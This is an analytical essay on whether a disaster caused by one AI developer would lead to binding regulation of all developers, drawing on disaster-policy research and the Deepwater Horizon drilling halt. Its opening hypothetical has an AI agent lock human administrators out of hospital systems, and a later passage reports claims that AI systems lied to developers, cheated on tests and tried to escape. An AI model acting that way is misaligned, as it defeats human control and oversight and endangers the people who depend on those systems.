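# Whether one AI developer's catastrophe would bring rules on all developers, and whether that rewards collective safety

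## The argument step by step

The companies that build the most capable AI systems compete hard with one another, but a disaster at one of them could change the law for all of them. Many people expect governments to do little about the dangers of advanced AI until such a disaster happens, and then to regulate the whole industry at once. Some conclude that each company therefore has a stake in its rivals' safety and should be spending money on it now. If they are right, companies have a commercial motive to pursue safety that doesn't depend on altruism or existing law.

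An imagined case helps show what must be true for the conclusion to hold. Company A rents out an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions, and a hospital software supplier uses it to maintain hospital systems. One weekend the agent locks human administrators out of those systems. Hospitals in several countries lose patient records, drug dispensing and ambulance dispatch, and several hundred people die before engineers regain control. Company B sells a similar agent, but it spent four months longer on testing, refused to give its agent that kind of access, and had no part in what happened.

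B might do well, since hospitals still want the software and A is ruined. It might instead lose half its customers in a month because hospital boards no longer care which developer made an agent. Or it might keep its customers but have to wait a year for government approval of its next model, under a statute that legislators wrote with A in mind. The claim that B had a selfish reason to care about A's safety depends on outcomes like the last two, and on B having foreseen them.

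Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. The disaster leads to binding law.
2. Any such law covers all developers, including those that had no part in the disaster.
3. Careful developers bear a real cost.
4. Developers foresee this cost and invest in collective safety before any disaster happens.
5. The rules and industry programmes that come out of the disaster make practice safer.

Premises 1 to 4 support the claim about incentives. Premise 5 supports a separate hope, that a disaster would at least leave the world better protected against the next one. A company that cares only about profit doesn't need to believe this.

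### The developers and the law before July 2026

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI. By mid-2026 all five had agreed to let a US government centre test their models before release, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington research institute. Before July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, the main binding rules on frontier developers were the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and a few American state laws. The EU Act requires them to report serious incidents, though LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of that duty legally uncertain. California adopted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, then amended it in March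 2026 to match California's law more closely, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois followed with SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The United States had no comprehensive federal statute. A bipartisan draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was still no consensus and that the president opposed regulation.

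### Terms for the disaster, its costs and the safety work

A *catastrophic failure* is an event in which one developer's AI kills many people or does damage on the scale of a major industrial disaster, while governments remain able to respond. As a legal measure of size, California's SB 53 sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (statute text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The hospital case is well above that threshold.

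A *warning shot* is an event that makes a larger future danger vivid to the public and policymakers. It can do great harm or be a near miss that hurts nobody. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists among its open questions how a warning shot could lead to useful changes, so even people who plan around such events do not assume that those changes will follow automatically.

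Political scientists have a narrower term, *focusing event*, for a sudden, harmful, widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to John Kingdon's 1984 work and prefers Thomas Birkland's stricter 1997 version. Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, concentrates that harm on a definable area or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. He wrote of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw.

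Kingdon also introduced the idea of the *policy window*, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises his view that these three run through the political system as independent streams. A disaster at company A would create a problem, but not a finished bill or a majority willing to vote for one.

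An *own penalty*, such as fines, damages or lost customers, falls only on the company that failed. A *shared penalty* falls on every company in the industry after one of them fails, and it can reach B in two ways. *Regulatory spillover* means that one company's failure leads governments to impose rules on the others. *Reputational spillover* means that one company's failure makes the others lose trust or market value, which can happen without legislation. *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'* (Sample, 2026) reports that the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge warned of something similar, a disaster that shatters confidence in AI as a whole. He compared it to the *Hindenburg*, the airship that burned in 1937.

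*Collective safety* is safety work that lowers the risk at several companies, such as shared methods, incident reports, common standards and mutual inspection. B's four extra months of testing do not count, but giving A its test suite would have. *Self-regulation* means safety rules that an industry sets and polices itself.

### Four ways a government can respond

People who predict that "government will act" after an AI disaster may mean any of four responses, which would affect company B very differently.

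A government can act against one company alone. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. No catastrophe had occurred, and the order did not restrict other developers' models. An order like this against one developer might even send its customers to a competitor.

Governments can also ask for voluntary commitments. Twenty leading companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. Two years later, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos because of its reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities, and a White House official then spoke of requiring models to "go through a process" before release. But the order that followed in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access. CSIS sees the episode as a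 sign that the administration's opposition to regulation has limits. It illustrates at least as well that a government can respond to alarm with a request instead of a requirement.

Premises 1 and 2 describe binding rules for the industry. SB 53 is a mild example. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much stronger rules in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares frontier models to aircraft and wants outside testers to examine every model above a threshold of computing power for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block the release of a model that failed.

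The last possibility is a halt to the technology itself. This differs from requiring a developer to switch off one model, a duty that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have created and that newer state bills have dropped. Under a halt, B would lose its frontier business however well it had behaved, so a halt would satisfy the premise about cost more fully than any licensing scheme. But premise 5 would have little to apply to, because there would no longer be an industry whose practice could improve.

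### How each premise can fail on its own

After the hospital disaster, legislators might hold months of hearings and pass no binding law. DeLeo and colleagues give school shootings as a case where events dominate the political agenda but seldom change policy, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. Even without a new law, B could lose customers to reputational spillover, and the developers could set up a programme that makes agents safer. The premise also requires the disaster to have made a difference. A law that follows it may have been coming anyway, since the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all passed without a catastrophic failure by a frontier developer.

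Even a strong law may not cover every developer. Legislators might regulate only hospital suppliers, or only agents with access to medical systems. They might also draw a line by size, as in SB 53, which reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California legislature stated in the same act that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks later and may then need further legislation. A statute also applies only within its jurisdiction, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) observed in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that private AI companies can generally relocate with ease.

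The laws passed so far seem to weaken the premise about cost. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what industry already did, while the heaviest proposals failed. Under such a law, a company that already publishes a safety framework and tests its models pays for some paperwork, while a careless rival pays for a safety department, so B might come out ahead. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* adds that many frontier companies are likely to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, in which case one more jurisdiction with the same rule costs them little. Anthropic helped to pass the three state laws and now asks for stricter ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that careful developers dread regulation as such. But a fair test of the premise would be a rule that an angry legislature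 wrote in a fortnight, rather than one the developer helped to shape.

The step about foresight is the hardest to defend. Askell and colleagues, then at OpenAI, treated responsible AI development as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all took care, yet each expects to gain by cutting corners. They listed the risk that unsafe products "could result in burdensome regulation of the industry" as one of several incentives to take care, but judged that the incentives as a whole seemed weaker in AI than in other industries. Two of their conditions for cooperation have opposite effects here. Companies cooperate more readily when everyone loses heavily if nobody takes care, but less readily when a careful company stands to lose anyway because others are careless. A rule imposed on B after A's accident adds to both losses. It gives B a reason to make A's accident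 less likely, but does not reward B for being careful in its own work.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives several grounds for doubting that B would act on that reason. No single firm could pay for a large enough catastrophe, because it can lose no more than it owns. A firm that diverts computing power and money to safety risks falling behind. Tools for controlling AI are easy to copy once released, so the firm that pays for them captures little of the benefit. Friedman proposes a statute under which, if one firm's catastrophe costs more than it can pay, the other firms cover the excess in proportion to how risky each one is. This would give firms a direct stake in one another's safety. Friedman thinks lawmakers would have to create that stake, whereas the argument assumes companies already feel it strongly enough to act on it.

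Tan (2025) is more pessimistic still. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two players racing to deploy a technology, where the winner takes nearly everything. A catastrophe harms both players equally, whichever of them caused it. A player choosing between deploying and waiting faces that loss either way, so even an enormous shared loss does not slow the race. Tan expects smaller disasters to fail as deterrents too, since the prize for winning stays intact. The result depends on second place being worth roughly nothing, but Askell and colleagues cite research in which late movers often do better than first movers. The result also concerns only when to deploy. Spending on a rival's safety is a different decision, because it changes how likely the loss is. Tan's model therefore gives more reason to doubt that a shared penalty would make companies slow down than to doubt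 that it would make them help one another.

Finally, every developer might comply with the new law, at real expense, and the next agent might still fail in the same way. DeLeo and colleagues argue that new legislation after a disaster is not evidence of learning, because many statutes just send more money to existing programmes. Developers, who have an obvious interest in the matter, have raised the same worry. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* warned that delay could bring "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that hampers progress without preventing harm.

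Accidents may be particularly hard to learn from in AI. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, and they redesigned the spacecraft. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, the companion to a book that argues for halting frontier AI, contrasts this with AI developers, who retrain a model until unexpected behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. The source is committed to opposing the industry, but a regulator who wants to forbid the cause of the hospital disaster would still have to know what it was.

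### Conduct before a disaster and conduct after it

Premise 4 is about what developers do before a disaster, and premise 5 is about what they and their regulators do after one. It is easy to confuse evidence for one with evidence for the other. American nuclear operators founded a body to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. However well that body worked, its founding date suggests that the operators did not act on their shared stake in advance, since they would otherwise have had such a body already. Conversely, developers might invest heavily in safety today because they fear regulation and never suffer a disaster, which would leave no evidence about whether post-disaster rules work.

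### Disasters outside the argument

All five premises assume that a government survives to legislate. The argument doesn't cover a disaster that leaves no functioning government, because no law, compliance costs or industry reform would follow. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the most dangerous systems would cause this kind of disaster. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", it says, and a disaster that people survive and regulate would almost necessarily come from a much weaker AI. It warns that people might then draw the wrong lessons, for instance that the world needs smarter AI quickly to defend itself. Amodei similarly distinguishes models that threaten public safety, as unsafe aircraft do, from later ones that might threaten humanity and call for harsher measures.

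The boundary is not sharp, since a government can survive a disaster and still be unable to enforce a rule. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists developments that could cause this, including the spread of AI hardware, continued progress in algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models, and warns that nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return has passed. In that situation, a legislature could respond to the hospital disaster with a strict law for every developer but be unable to make unwilling companies comply.

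## When a disaster leads to new law

If the government survives the hospital disaster and can still enforce the laws it passes, Premise 1 depends on what legislators do over the following months. Political scientists have studied this period closely after disasters in other fields. They agree that disasters draw attention, but are much less sure that attention leads to new law. Thomas Birkland, whose definition of a focusing event most of them use, has become more doubtful of this over time.

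### How an event takes over the agenda

In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He and later scholars describe a common sequence. Before the disaster, a small circle of officials, companies and specialists handles the subject, usually without publicity and usually in favour of leaving things as they are. When the disaster happens, the public hears of it as soon as officials do, so the circle can't settle the matter privately. People who already wanted change say that the event proves existing policy has failed, and that their own proposal would have prevented the disaster or reduced the harm. Their opponents try to make the debate narrow and technical again. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, environmental groups testified before Congress much more often and named particular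 spills, while oil industry representatives testified less often and discussed spills in general.

In the conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) argues that more attention doesn't always bring more clarity, and that a large event can become a symbol that each group interprets in its own way. He calls his earlier account too mechanical. It assumed that a disaster makes the causes of a problem clearer, so that policymakers learn from it and fix what went wrong.

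His main example is the attacks of September 11, 2001. The hijackers succeeded because they could carry small weapons through airport checkpoints and get into cockpits that did not lock. Congress eventually dealt with both weaknesses, but its first major response was the Patriot Act, a bundle of criminal justice measures, many of which the political right had sought for years. Congress passed it long before the commission that investigated the attacks gave an official account of what had gone wrong, which came in 2004.

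The hospital disaster could easily lead to a similar dispute over blame. One group would blame company A, and another the software supplier that gave A's agent so much access. Others would blame hospitals for keeping no paper backup, or governments for neglecting cybersecurity. Each explanation suggests a different law, and only blaming company A leads naturally to rules for frontier developers.

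How strongly a group can press its explanation of a disaster depends partly on whether it was already organised. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) reports that most focusing events, such as disasters, change which issues dominate a field, but that the politics afterwards varies considerably with the type of event and how the people who work on the issue are organised.

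### From the agenda to a statute

Kingdon's three streams explain why draft proposals have to exist before a disaster. A disaster can make officials recognise a problem overnight, and sometimes it changes the politics as well, but it doesn't produce a proposal. Attention usually moves to something else before anyone can write a good bill from scratch.

Someone also has to join the streams. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs, meaning advocates for a proposal or an idea. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, treats them as indispensable to this process. After an AI disaster, they might be legislators with a stalled bill, campaigners, or the AI companies themselves. Brookings cites research by Khanal and colleagues, who argue that large technology companies now work in all three streams by drawing attention to some problems rather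 than others, presenting their own products as solutions, and paying for lobbying and research.

Later scholars found that Kingdon explained how a subject reaches the agenda better than he explained how a bill becomes law. Brookings describes a revision by Herweg and colleagues that divides the policy window into two. In the first, supporters attach a proposal to a problem. In the second, they must overcome vetoes and party divisions and win enough votes to pass it. In Øvald's later version, the first window produces only a commitment to act, and the bargaining is still to come. A president who promised after the hospital disaster that it must never happen again would have made such a commitment. Journalists might report it as the beginning of regulation, but company B would not yet have any new rules to follow.

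There is a little evidence specific to AI. According to Brookings, Schiff (2024) found that public attention to AI in general on social media influences what members of Congress pay attention to. When Schiff separated the topics, the influence appeared for AI's economic effects but not for its ethics. The study covered ordinary public interest, and several hundred deaths would be a very different signal. Still, the finding suggests that legislators pick out the parts of a public worry that suit their existing priorities.

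### How long attention lasts

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described five stages through which he thought many American domestic problems pass:

1. A bad condition exists, but only some experts and interest groups worry about it.
2. A dramatic series of events, or something else, produces alarm, together with confidence that the country can solve the problem soon.
3. People gradually find out what a solution would cost. They also realise that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit many of them, as smog comes from cars.
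4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, some prefer not to think about it, others are bored, and a newer problem is usually reaching its own second stage.
5. The problem remains in the background, with occasional revivals. The agencies and programmes that government created in the meantime almost always survive.

Downs expected this to happen to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and stop being exciting. The hospital disaster fits the first two descriptions well, because most users of AI agents would be unharmed and would still want them. It is harder to guess whether AI would stop being exciting.

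Premise 1 depends heavily on whether the law passes before or after people reach the third stage. Peters and Hogwood (1985) noted in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* that Downs had left this unclear. If a legislature creates an agency while people are still alarmed, the agency remains after they lose interest. But if people count the cost first, the legislature may never create one.

Peters and Hogwood tested the cycle by coding 2,071 events in which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Activity peaked when public concern was highest or just afterwards, then declined, but not to its original level. In the areas where they could make the comparison, such as defence and welfare, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. They counted by decade,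 and many of the surges came from the Depression, war and the social programmes of the 1960s rather than from accidents. The study is therefore better evidence that institutions outlast public interest than that disasters create them. But it means that a scare lasting a few months could leave company B with a regulator for decades.

Peters and Hogwood also point out that the politics of changing an existing programme differ from those of starting one, because the subject is already accepted as government's business. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier developers and could tighten them after a disaster. Congress has passed no comparable statute, so it would have to begin earlier in the process.

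### Treaties after Chernobyl and Fukushima

People who expect an AI disaster to bring strict rules often cite Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on April 26, 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected abnormal radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only under Swedish pressure. Yet within five months governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on early notice of a nuclear accident and one on helping the country where it happens.

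Several things made this possible. Radioactive traces led to one Soviet reactor, so the cause was not in serious dispute. The fallout had harmed many countries, which gave them a common interest. The International Atomic Energy Agency, part of the UN system, already had the Soviet Union as a member and employed both nuclear specialists and lawyers who could draft treaties. The Soviet leadership also faced foreign pressure while promising greater openness. Without the agency, governments would first have had to agree on a forum during the Cold War. Governments spent nine years negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, though that treaty was far more complicated.

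The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 25 more years of experience by then, but its members adopted only a non-binding action plan. A severe accident and a competent agency were evidently not enough to produce binding rules. Part of the explanation is probably that Chernobyl had exposed one specific gap, the lack of any duty on states to warn their neighbours of a radioactive release. Governments could close that gap without giving up much, and by 2011 they had done so. The remaining gaps concerned how each country designs and runs its reactors, which governments are more reluctant to let a treaty control.

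Even the Chernobyl conventions support the argument about AI less than people who cite them tend to assume. They require governments to warn each other and cooperate, but they set no rules for how operators build or run reactors. An AI equivalent would require governments to tell one another about dangerous incidents, which might be very useful but would hardly affect company B.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was far more demanding of industry. Two chemists published the basic hypothesis in 1974, but chemical companies lobbied successfully against regulation for about ten years. In 1985 scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and this discovery, rather than a disaster with identifiable victims, triggered the treaty. By that time the UN's environment programme had built a framework for negotiation, and the chemical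 company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes, which turned it from a leading opponent of regulation into a supporter. The Reagan administration, though generally hostile to regulation, argued for a strong treaty.

COVID-19 harmed people in every country, but governments never agreed on where the virus came from, and rivalry between the United States and China made that dispute worse. In December 2021, governments decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty. The agreement they finished in 2025 has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

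These cases suggest that an AI disaster is more likely to lead to new law if investigators can establish the cause quickly, if a competent body and a proposal already exist, and if powerful interests either gain from the new rule or lose little. It also helps if the public can picture the victims. Birkland notes that a plane crash gets far more attention than a larger number of deaths in separate car accidents. The hospital disaster may get less attention for the same reason, because its victims would die in many different hospitals, where people die every day.

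But four cases can't show how much each condition matters, since they differ in nearly everything. All four are also about treaties. A national legislature doesn't have to persuade other governments, so it might pass a strict law after a disaster that produced no treaty. Birkland mentions that the debate about nuclear power revived in both Europe and the United States after Fukushima. Countries came to different conclusions.

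### Attention without much law

The American school shootings that DeLeo and colleagues cite show that a disaster can lead to little new law even when the cause of death is obvious and the victims have everyone's sympathy. The killings at Columbine High School in 1999, at Virginia Tech in 2007, at Sandy Hook in 2012 and in Parkland in 2018 all received enormous attention. Birkland and Regina Lawrence studied how journalists and Congress explained the shootings. Explanations included easy access to guns, violent entertainment, lax parents, communities that neglected young people and underfunded prevention programmes. The range of explanations was about the same in the news and in Congress, but the range of laws that followed was much narrower. Congress legislated for harsher penalties and more money for school security and violence prevention.

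Congress chose these measures partly because they were feasible. The federal government does not run schools, and the Constitution makes it very hard to restrict the content of films and games. Stricter gun laws had a powerful opponent in the National Rifle Association. Birkland describes how the association and its allies delayed action by arguing that it was wrong to exploit a tragedy for political gain and unwise to legislate in haste. They only needed to keep the argument about guns going until people had moved on. Congress did pass a modest gun law in 2022, after another school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, but that was 23 years after Columbine.

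The comparison with AI is imperfect. The constitutional obstacle would be smaller, because Congress has wide power to regulate companies that sell software across state lines, but the political obstacle might not be. Developers and their customers would have good reasons to ask for a careful investigation before any legislation, and in such a technical case the request would sound reasonable to almost everyone.

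Natural disasters, by contrast, have produced a great deal of American law. Birkland, in *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), lists fifteen federal acts on natural hazards between 1950 and 2004. Most of that policy was about paying for past damage. A 1988 act created grants for making communities less vulnerable, but communities could receive them only after a disaster, and over the next eight years spending on them was less than 2 percent of spending on general disaster relief. The first explicit programme to prevent damage from natural hazards of every kind before a disaster began only in 2000, although a later study found that each dollar spent on such work brought four dollars of benefits. Birkland's explanation is that politicians gain more from immediate and plentiful relief than from well-aimed prevention.

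A government could respond to the hospital disaster in the same spirit, with one law compensating the families and another paying hospitals to install backup systems. Both laws would fit a prediction that "government will act" after an AI disaster, but neither would impose anything on company B.

### What lists of reforms leave out

Arguments that disasters bring regulation usually rely on a list of examples, such as the American drug law of 1938, which followed mass poisoning by a medicine. People tend to compile these lists by starting with a famous law and looking back for the disaster before it, which they nearly always find. This method leaves out disasters that didn't lead to important laws. Suppose there were a hundred serious industrial disasters over some period, and ten of them led to important laws. Someone who studied those ten laws would find a disaster behind every one and might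 conclude that disasters reliably bring reform, even though only one in ten did.

Researchers call this selecting on the outcome, and they can make this mistake themselves. Birkland admits that scholars tend to study fields prone to disasters, and so may be choosing cases by the result they want to explain. The problem is worse for writers on AI who repeatedly return to Chernobyl. A better study would list every event above a fixed level of harm, including the forgotten ones, and follow each for a fixed time. In his early work, Birkland looked at the two years after each event, but he measured the attention each event received rather than the laws that resulted.

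Such lists also include changes that were under way before the disasters credited with them. Birkland cites research by Baumgartner and Jones, who found that the alliance of officials and legislators promoting American nuclear power had collapsed by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident, which people commonly say ended the industry's growth. Birkland now thinks events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but do not create new policies by themselves.

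Nobody has a reliable figure for how often a disaster of a given size leads to binding law, so any estimate for AI has to rest on the particular circumstances. Some of these favour premise 1. Legislators already have drafts to work from, including Amodei's proposal and several bills before Congress in 2026, and existing laws they could amend. An AI disaster would also harm people under governments that disagree about regulation, and at least one of those governments would probably act. Premise 1 is therefore fairly plausible for Europe or California and much less certain for Congress.

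### The dispute over AI warning shots

Most people who worry about AI think that only a disaster will make governments regulate it. They argue that legislatures mostly react to events, because a politician who restricts a popular technology over an abstract danger takes a risk for no visible reward, while after a disaster voters have seen the danger themselves. A few even say they hope for a warning shot. Governments in Europe and the American states have already passed several AI laws without a disaster, but those laws are mild, and supporters of this view could say that only a disaster would bring stricter ones.

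Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that a disaster would persuade only people who already understood what such an event would mean. In the hospital case, the first reports would come from one hospital at a time, and administrators might blame a power cut or a bad software update. Lawyers would encourage whatever explanation protected their clients. By the time investigators had traced the disaster to A's agent, many people would have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. These campaigners conclude that they have to explain the danger beforehand, as they would if no disaster ever came.

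This agrees well with what Birkland found about competing explanations, but it may overstate what a new law requires. The Patriot Act required an alarmed public and a group of legislators and officials who had their measures ready, but not a public that understood terrorism. A fairly small number of prepared people could be enough to produce a law, though it might not be a good one.

Others argued in August 2026 that strict rules on AI do not require a disaster. They said concern about AI had been growing for more than fifteen years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. Job losses or incidents that do little harm, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, might create the political will for them. They also thought the usual comparisons with past disasters were misleading. Politicians could wait for most of those disasters because their own lives were not at stake, but an AI that could kill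 everyone would threaten them too. They argued that politicians should therefore treat it as they would a possible war, and gave the example of nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one.

That example is better evidence that governments will pay attention to a mortal danger than that they will make binding rules about it. Governments saw the danger of nuclear weapons early, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both said that they wanted complete nuclear disarmament. But they said so after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they never agreed on terms, partly because each feared the other more than it feared the weapons. Politicians would respond to AI in the same way only if they believed that it might kill them.

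Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book the If Anyone Builds It site accompanies, doubt that people will heed warnings. AI systems have already lied to their developers, cheated on tests and tried in experiments to escape, and by their account the response has been "a collective shrug". Each new incident is only slightly worse than the last, so it seems like old news. Their main precedent for a large shock is COVID-19. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The pandemic may or may not have started with a leak, but such research was still largely unrestricted worldwide in August 2025. The subject had also become more partisan, which may have made restrictions harder to pass.

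There are reasons not to generalise too far from either example. Many of the AI warnings on their list came from laboratory tests. A test that harms nobody is a focusing event in Birkland's sense only if the public sees in it the possibility of real harm, so indifference to such tests is weak evidence of how people would react to hundreds of deaths in a weekend. One difference between COVID-19 and Chernobyl is that only Chernobyl had an agreed cause. The pandemic also led to a treaty, though a weak one that did not cover the research that worried these experts.

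Yudkowsky and Soares think a strong response is possible. They observe that the United States responded to September 11 by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attack, because some officials already wanted to do so and the attack gave them an excuse. They suggest that politicians might similarly use a minor disaster with a relatively weak AI to ban developing superintelligence, if enough of them were ready.

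They and the campaigners are concerned with whether people would draw the right lesson, but Premise 1 could hold even if people drew the wrong one. A legislature that completely misunderstood the hospital disaster could still pass a binding law on AI developers, and company B would have to obey it. B's exposure would then depend heavily on which bills others had already written, some of which might have nothing to do with how A's agent failed.

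## When new rules reach companies that did not fail

A government could respond to the hospital disaster with binding measures that apply only to company A. American officials halted deepwater drilling across the oil industry after one rig exploded in 2010, but after a robotaxi injured a pedestrian in 2023, California stopped only the company that ran it. In both cases an agency acted within six weeks, under powers it already had. Premise 2 therefore needs an explanation of why competitors lost months of work after one accident but were free to expand after the other.

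### Deepwater drilling after 2010

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers. The oil spill that followed was the largest ever in American waters, at about 206 million gallons over 87 days (Ramseur and Hagerty, 2014, *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*).

On May 28, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to drilling new deepwater wells. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Issues Directive to Guide Safe, Six-Month Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010) set out the terms two days later. Every operator drilling a new well in more than 500 feet of water had to stop at the next safe opportunity, and with a few exceptions the department would consider no new permits. Wells already producing oil could continue. Operators in shallow water were exempt from the halt, but the new rules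 in the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Issues Directive to Guide Implementation of Stronger Safety Requirements* (2010) applied to them as well.

BP's competitors argued much as company B would. At a congressional hearing in June 2010, the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell testified alongside BP's top American executive and tried to distance themselves from BP. "We would not have drilled the way they did," said Rex Tillerson of ExxonMobil, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010).

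Henry Waxman, who chaired the House committee, had asked all five companies for their spill response plans. He explained in *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* (2010) that one contractor had written all five and called them "cookie cutter" plans. Much of the text was identical, and four of the plans discussed how to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico. The companies also relied on the same contractor for clean-up equipment and on the same stock of oil-dispersing chemicals in one Mississippi town. Waxman wanted stricter laws and had a reason to make the companies look alike, but the plans were the companies' own documents.

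Tillerson and Waxman could both have been right, because Tillerson was talking about preventing a blowout and Waxman about stopping one. A company can be more careful than its rival about preventing an accident and still be no better at stopping one. Company B tested its agent for four extra months, but if it has no better way than Company A to regain control of an agent that has locked people out, legislators will learn this at the first hearing.

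Companies that serviced the rigs sued, and on June 22 Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the halt. His ruling in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010) is probably the clearest statement of the case against punishing a whole industry. At least nineteen companies besides BP had deepwater rigs at work, and the order covered 33 rigs that had not failed, most of which had passed inspection after the explosion. The law allowed the department to suspend rigs one at a time, but Feldman saw no sign that officials had considered doing so. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. Eight of the experts the department had consulted also publicly disagreed with a blanket halt.

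The department did have some evidence about other rigs. In one study, shear rams, the blades meant to cut through the pipe in an emergency, failed on three of the six rigs tested. Feldman could not see how that supported 500 feet in particular as the threshold for the halt.

His ruling did little to help the competitors. An appeals court refused on July 8 to suspend it, but four days later Salazar withdrew his order and issued another. According to a later order of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, the new halt covered rigs with particular kinds of blowout preventer, the equipment that seals a well when pressure gets out of control, instead of all rigs in water beyond a certain depth. Mostly the same companies had to stay idle, but the government now had a better argument for stopping those that had done nothing wrong, because they shared the same kinds of equipment.

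Salazar ended the halt on October 12, about seven weeks early. According to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Salazar* (2010), before resuming drilling, every operator had to show that it could promptly get equipment to contain a blowout, and its chief executive had to certify that it complied with all regulations, including new ones on drilling safety.

A national commission appointed by President Obama published its findings the following January. It concluded that "the root causes are systemic" and not a few rogue decisions, as Scientific American's *Safety First* reported. Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report* quotes its view that the mistakes of BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, "place in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry". As evidence, the Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* reports that Halliburton's affiliates had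 worked on most producing deepwater wells, and that dozens of companies lost control of wells in the Gulf a total of 79 times between 1996 and 2009. Workers also died more than four times as often per hour in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. If the same company is safer under another country's rules, the American rules are part of the problem, and the government can't fix them by punishing BP.

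One of the new rules required every operator to have a complete system for managing safety. The department had wanted this requirement since the early 2000s, but the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, had resisted it. The department announced it in September 2010. This is close to Birkland's description of an event that breaks a deadlock over an existing proposal.

An agency with broad powers over the whole industry wrote the rules that reached BP's competitors, and Congress had little to do with them. Ramseur and Hagerty found that Congress passed several bills related to the spill but that only one, the RESTORE Act of 2012, had a lasting effect on how the country deals with spills. That act sends 80 percent of certain pollution fines to the Gulf coast, so companies that did not spill anything pay nothing under it.

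#### How the rules changed later

The department's main rule on blowout preventers came in 2016, six years after the explosion. According to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, the Trump administration revised the rule in 2019, the Biden administration revised it again in 2023, and the second Trump administration proposed further changes in February 2026. In 2019, the U.S. Department of the Interior said in *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* that it was removing unnecessary burdens while maintaining safety. In 2023, it said in *Interior Department Finalizes Well Control Rule to Strengthen Offshore Safety Standards* that the 2019 version had weakened some safety provisions.

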